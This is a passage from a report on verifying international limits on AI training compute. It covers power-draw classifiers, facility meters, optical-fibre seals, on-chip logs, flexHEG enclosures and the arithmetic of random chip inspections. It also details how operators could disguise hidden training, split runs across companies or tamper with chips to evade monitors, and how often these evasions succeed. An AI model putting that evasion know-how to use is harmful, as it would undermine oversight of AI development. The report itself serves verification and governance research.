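| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed and where it keeps its data | 0.34 | 34,000 |
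| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those of a real language model | 0.071 | 7,100 |
| The chip is already warm, which narrows the range of idle power | 0.059 | 5,900 |

Even the tightest limit allows the 5,000 hidden chips in the example. It also depends on conditions that a verifier can't yet establish. A verifier has no trustworthy way to read the clock speed from outside, and without that reading, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The last two conditions are assumptions about what the operator is doing.

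The conversion to a whole cluster is rough because the researchers measured single A100s, using the chips' own energy counters, and have no formula for many chips sharing a power supply. An external meter would also pick up cooling and other equipment, which would increase the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues would also check whether declared jobs were taking longer than they should, which could mean the chips were spending part of their time on something else.

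### Recognising work from its current

The rise and fall of a chip's power draw, which a total energy figure leaves out, can help identify the type of work. In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp published tests with a probe clamped around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because power dips while the chip updates the model's weights.

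They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. For three of the disguises, a classifier that had learned from the other methods caught at least 99 per cent of the training. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the training under the fourth, which updates a small set of added weights and mixes these updates with answers to queries. A rule that detects the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. But the researchers wrote that rule to catch this disguise, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work against a new one.

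Kimpson's monitor flags anything unlike its recordings of declared work. In a test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of answering queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the test used one small model on one GPU, and a verifier would have to record every kind of work that an operator declares.

Even a little hidden training can corrupt those recordings. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the monitor from detecting the hardest disguise. Alarms also need investigating, because they show only that the work was undeclared. A harmless simulation that the operator forgot to declare would set one off.

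Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead studied a single meter on a whole facility's electricity supply. About once a second in a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers adapted a sonar method to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

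In simulations, the method detected undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The best disguise, which varies the amount of work in each training step, escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same quality.

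These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them in a real data centre. The simulated training used at least 20 per cent of the facility's AI power, whereas 5,000 chips out of 100,000 would use about 5 per cent, so a verifier would probably need separate meters for smaller groups of racks. Kimpson and colleagues also note that enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm altogether.

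### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

A verifier can only meter data centres it has found. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared ones by their heat. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s give off 70 megawatts of heat, which is hard to conceal. But a verifier can't tell from an infrared image whether the computers inside are training a model or forecasting the weather.

Small clusters are much harder to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a group of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. That would matter for a ban on research, though not for a rule that applies only to the use of thousands of chips for months. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

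Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until their destruction and checking random samples. If 5,000 of a country's million registered chips have gone to a secret site, a verifier who asks to see 600 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Sampling can't find chips that were never registered, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers have already moved enough chips to China to build the example cluster four times over.

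Scher ranks whistleblowers first among sources of evidence about secret projects and suggests the US financial regulator's programme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers are less likely to expose small projects, because one person could run eight chips, while a hidden cluster of thousands needs builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

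### In the chip or outside it

Researchers disagree about whether verifiers should rely on records made inside the chip or on measurements from outside, though some work on both. Kulp, for example, co-wrote both the 2025 paper that called for signed on-chip meters and the 2026 study of external probes.

The best argument for on-chip methods is that the chip handles the code and data directly. A signed workload certificate could identify the exact model that a chip trained, while a power meter can at best indicate that some training took place. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip methods to eventually have the smallest margin of error. These methods could also deal with chips at unknown sites if the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to work, although few states would let a rival issue that licence.

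Measuring from outside the chip avoids relying on the chip's keys, which the operator may have extracted, or on its maker, which a rival state may distrust. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features in 2024 alone. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier can add meters to chips already in use and replace a faulty meter without replacing the chip.

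But external devices also sit in the operator's building, and the operator may suspect them of spying. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably need continuous on-site supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, scan the devices before installation, and take a random sample apart.

External measurement looks like the safer foundation for an agreement between rivals in the next few years, because neither side has to trust chips that the other already owns. That would change if manufacturers could build a chip that a rival state could inspect and trust. Until then, a chip's log is still useful as a detailed declaration that can be checked against meter readings. An operator can easily forge an "idle" record, but it would also have to make the chip's electrical current look idle while the chip was training a model.

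## Combining logs with seals and inspections

Nuclear inspectors already use a device that is both a seal and a log. It closes a container with a loop of optical fibre and keeps an authenticated record of each time someone opens the loop. A verifier of AI chips would need something similar, because a log depends on physical protection for its keys and sensors, and a seal without a log can't show when someone broke it.

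### Electronic seals

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), a seal that sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening. The IAEA knew of no way to cut the fibre and splice it again between two pulses.

The electronics sit in a housing with switches that detect opening and a lining of fine wires that detects drilling. If someone gets in, the seal erases the keys it uses to authenticate its data. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures that the seal always has enough power to do this.

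*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that develops electronic seals, lists what the IAEA required of them in 1998. The seals had to store 1,000 time-stamped events, each with a serial number. These events included interference with the loop or case, the seal's condition, and inspectors' actions. Recording these actions helps expose inspectors who claim visits they never made.

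An inspector checks both the physical seal and its log:

- The container should have no holes, cuts or new welds.
- The loop and the seal's housing should show no damage.
- The seal should still hold its keys, and its data should pass the authentication check.
- The serial numbers in the log should have no gaps, and each opening should match work that the site declared.

According to Sandia's slides, a container is as important as the seal that closes it, and verifying containers is a complex problem that had received too little attention. For some nuclear containers, the IAEA uses a laser to map cracks and dents, then compares the map with an earlier one to see whether anyone has cut the container open and welded it shut. A server would be harder to enclose because it needs openings for cables and cooling.

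In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had begun to replace EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, then in use at eight facilities in four countries. The word "asymmetric" suggests that the new seal uses public-key signatures, whereas EOSS uses shared secret keys, which, like MACs, are poorly suited to use between treaty partners.

### What a seal does for a log

Cryptography protects a reading only after a device has signed it. Before that, the verifier has to rely on physical protection. The IAEA therefore puts the optical sensor, critical electronics and secret keys of its newer surveillance cameras inside one core that detects tampering. Outside technicians can replace other parts of the camera without compromising the data's authenticity.

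If a sensor doesn't sign its own readings, the cable carrying them also needs protection. Sandia's slides describe running such cables through metal conduit, which an inspector examines by eye, and call for a better method.

Today's AI chips send their activity readings to the log unsigned, through the driver on the host computer. A verifier could seal the host and the chip into one enclosure, but the operator could still replace the driver over the network without touching the seal. To trust the readings, the verifier would need either the chip to sign them or control of the host's software.

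A seal also has to cover whatever the sensor measures. Hauliers falsified tachograph readings by holding a magnet beside a sealed sensor. Similarly, an operator might leave a power meter untouched and supply the chips through a second cable, so the verifier would need to seal or inspect every route electricity could take to the chips.

### What a log does for a seal

An electronic seal records when it was broken. Without that record, inspectors would know only that the break happened sometime in the weeks between visits. The seal can also report an opening remotely, and *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) lists timely detection among the main advantages of powered seals. The drawbacks include higher cost and periodic maintenance.

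The date of an opening is especially useful after a key theft, because the verifier can't tell from the signatures alone when the key was stolen. Suppose the theft required opening the server, and the server's seal recorded only one opening, on 4 September. The verifier can then keep trusting the key for earlier records and treat later ones as suspect.

Sealing the example cluster would be a large job. With eight chips in each server, it has 12,500 servers, more than half the number of seals the IAEA has installed at nuclear facilities worldwide (over 23,000). Servers also need repairs, and if each of 80 daily faults required opening a server, the seals would record 2,400 openings a month.

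IAEA inspectors could not attend that many repairs. EOSS is reusable, and the site's own staff may attach it, but inspectors must verify it before anyone detaches it. That requirement suits a container that stays closed for months better than a server that might fail twice in a week.

The verifier could compare server openings with the operator's repair records and investigate any that didn't match. But a TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, and the average GPU repair takes about 18, so an attack could pass for a repair. The IAEA can connect its seals to cameras, so that opening a seal triggers a recording. An operator might accept cameras that record only while a server is open, though the cameras could still capture commercial secrets.

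A fibre loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal could close a whole row of racks. This would reduce the number of seals, but each one would have to be opened more often, because a row of 100 servers would need a repair on about two days in every three.

Some seals will also fail without any tampering. The IAEA puts the availability of its electronic seals and other monitoring systems above 99.9 per cent, measured by failures per use. Even at that level, reading all 12,500 seals once could produce up to a dozen failures for the verifier to investigate.

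### Which attacks each method reveals

| Attack | Log | Seal | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alters an old record | A mismatch with a hash held elsewhere | Nothing, unless the operator opened the enclosure | A difference between the chip's stored log and the verifier's copy |
| The operator steals a key | Nothing, unless the chip and its clone both report | The time of the opening, if the theft required one | Physical damage, if the attack left any |
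| The operator feeds in false readings | Nothing, if the readings are plausible | Interference with a sealed sensor or cable | A hidden device, or a disagreement with the inspector's own meter |
| The operator swaps a chip | An unfamiliar identity, unless the operator copied the old key | The time of the opening | The wrong serial number |
| A chip does unlogged work | A gap, unless the operator fills it with false records | Nothing, if the enclosure stays closed | Tampered logging hardware, or an unregistered chip |

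Unlogged work is the hardest to expose because the operator may not need to open any sealed hardware. If a firmware flaw lets the operator switch off logging remotely, the seals will stay intact. The verifier then has to find the altered firmware or use outside evidence, such as power readings or taps on the cluster's traffic.

### How many chips to inspect

A verifier can't inspect 100,000 chips every month, so Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample large enough that it is likely to include at least one chip from any large training run. On each chip, the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes of the model's weights, and looks for tampering with the logging hardware. The operator must then account for the hashes.

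The number of inspections needed, s, is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × Tₘ ÷ T

where

q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants.
- H is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and a is the number one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days, and Tₘ is the length of each inspection period.
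- C is the total number of chips.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

Inspecting one randomly chosen chip finds evidence with probability q. This equals the chance that the chip took part in the run multiplied by the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot.

Suppose an operator completes a prohibited run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. This is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The verifier inspects every 30 days and wants a 90 per cent chance of detection.

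1. An H100 working at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs about 114,600 chip-days, or 3,820 chips for 30 days.
2. Those chips are 3.82 per cent of the cluster.
3. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them take at least one during the run.
4. Each inspection therefore has a 3.63 per cent chance of finding evidence.
5. The chance that 63 inspections all miss is just under 10 per cent.

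About 63 random inspections a month are therefore enough if the logs are intact. Real chips don't work at full speed, so the operator would need more chips, which would make the run easier to find.

This example assumes that any snapshot from the run is evidence of a violation, as it would be under a ban on a particular kind of training. If the rule instead limits total computation, a snapshot taken before the run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H. A verifier can compensate by halving H in the formula, which raises the number of inspections in this example to 126.

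Operators gain little by using fewer chips for longer. If the operator used 382 chips for ten months, each inspection would be a tenth as likely to reach one of them, but the verifier would make ten times as many inspections before the run ended. Shavit found that stretching a run reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

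Splitting a run between companies is a better way to evade inspection. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each contributed 382 chips to a run, a verifier who inspected only one company would need about ten times as many inspections as if that company had used all 3,820. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one large operator and sampling from their combined chips.

### If the operator has tampered with every chip

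If the chips have already sent their hashes out of the building, the verifier can read the hashes without visiting the chips. The 3,820 chips would send about 11,500 hashes in 30 days, and the operator would have to account for every hash. Inspectors would mainly need to check whether the chips were reporting accurately.

If the operator has tampered with all 3,820 chips so that none of their logs contains incriminating evidence, the verifier can succeed only by recognising the tampering. The formula then uses the chance that an inspector recognises a tampered chip instead of the chance that the chip took a snapshot.

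| Chance of recognising a tampered chip | Chance that one inspection succeeds | Inspections needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.82% | 60 |
| 50% | 1.91% | 120 |
| 10% | 0.38% | 602 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

If inspectors can recognise every tampered chip, they need slightly fewer inspections than they would with intact logs, because every tampered chip carries evidence, while 5 per cent of untampered chips took no snapshot.

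Shavit expects most hardware attacks to damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Later attacks such as TEE.fail, which can leave the processor looking untouched, make that expectation seem optimistic. Seals could raise the chance that an inspector recognizes a tampered chip, but given Johnston's results, a verifier shouldn't assume that chance is 100 per cent without testing the seal against skilled attackers.

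For a single cluster, even a 10 per cent chance might be workable. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 602 inspections a month would need seven or eight inspectors. The 5,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would take about 460 inspections over their three-month run.

Inspecting chips worldwide is a much larger task. Shavit considers a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere within 30 days would take about 232,000 inspections a year, which would need 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. If the operator had tampered with every chip in the run and inspectors recognised only one tampered chip in ten, the same task would need about 2,200 inspectors.

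Inspectors can also mistake ordinary wear for tampering. If they misjudged 1 per cent of intact chips, 602 inspections would produce about six false alarms, compared with an average of 2.3 correct findings. The verifier would need a slower second test, perhaps in a laboratory, before accusing anyone.

### A guarantee processor inside an enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building the seal and the monitor into the AI hardware. In this design, called *flexHEG*, a *guarantee processor* observes the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used in a training run. A *secure enclosure* protects the hardware from physical attack.

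The designers want the hardware and software to be open source, so that rival states can look for hidden surveillance or control. The guarantee processor would accept later changes to the rules only if enough of the parties had approved them.

In the version with the strongest guarantees, the guarantee processor sits in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's own reports. One way to build this is to modify the network card, which connects the chip to other chips. Companies other than the chipmaker may be able to do that.

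Tamper evidence is enough for verifying past use, as long as large-scale tampering can't stay hidden, but enforcing promises about future use requires an enclosure with a tamper response. The proposal bases this distinction on two kinds of adversary. A *covert* adversary will cheat only if it can still appear innocent, so evidence should deter it. An *overt* adversary no longer cares about appearances, so the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can extract its keys or bypass the rules.

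The claim about past use is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. As the inspection figures show, whether large-scale tampering would stay hidden depends on how reliably inspectors recognise it and how many chips they visit. Inspections also find tampering only after it has happened. With monthly inspections, an operator could finish a 30-day training run before the verifier found the broken seals, and would keep the model.

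A tamper response could prevent that, but false alarms would be expensive. If each chip had its own enclosure and one in 1,000 triggered by accident each year, the example cluster would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. An operator would also worry that an attacker might trigger the enclosures deliberately.

Software or firmware would be the quickest way to introduce flexHEG, but both rely on the limited security of existing chips. Attackers have bypassed firmware checks on some devices by briefly disturbing the voltage as the device verifies a signature. Adding separate hardware to existing chips would take longer, and an attacker might be able to disconnect it. Building flexHEG into new chips would be more secure. According to the proposal's estimate, these chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work.

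### An IAEA-like standard

Ansari wants governance hardware to meet a standard like the IAEA's. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an IAEA advisory group expressed its standard in four quantities and proposed values for them in 1977. Three of these quantities have counterparts in Shavit's formula.

| IAEA quantity | Counterpart for AI chips |
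|---|---|
| Significant quantity of nuclear material | The size of training run the verifier wants to catch (H) |
| Detection time | The inspection period (Tₘ) |
| Detection probability | The chance of catching the run (p) |
| False-alarm probability | Not in the formula |

Shavit's 30 days is close to the IAEA's target for its most urgent cases. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives a goal of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. A month may be too long for AI, because an operator can copy a finished model within hours, while a state that has diverted uranium still has to make a weapon.

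An IAEA-like standard also requires seals designed for a hostile owner. In domestic use, the site's owner usually wants the seal to work. Critics writing in Disarmament Diplomacy complained that the IAEA had adopted seals developed for domestic use in the US, including its metal seal, with only minor changes. Staff at US laboratories replied that they had modified the seals before the IAEA adopted them.

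AI hardware is far from meeting the standard. Ansari's own survey finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through one.

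Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. FlexHEG's designers wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything built into the chip. The delay matters because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few places, which makes common hardware rules practical, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken.

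Electronic seals, cameras and random inspections are available now. A treaty could start with those and with hashes sent to outside witnesses, then add signed on-chip measurements as manufacturers develop them. The early system would be better at detecting physical tampering than at identifying what a chip had computed.

The combined system would also depend on continued access. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in a letter of 29 January that, without declarations and access to the affected sites, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, but a state may give a reason that other parties find credible. If inspectors lost access to an AI cluster, the verifier could still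 check old records against the hashes it had received, but it could not tell whether the chips sending new hashes were intact.
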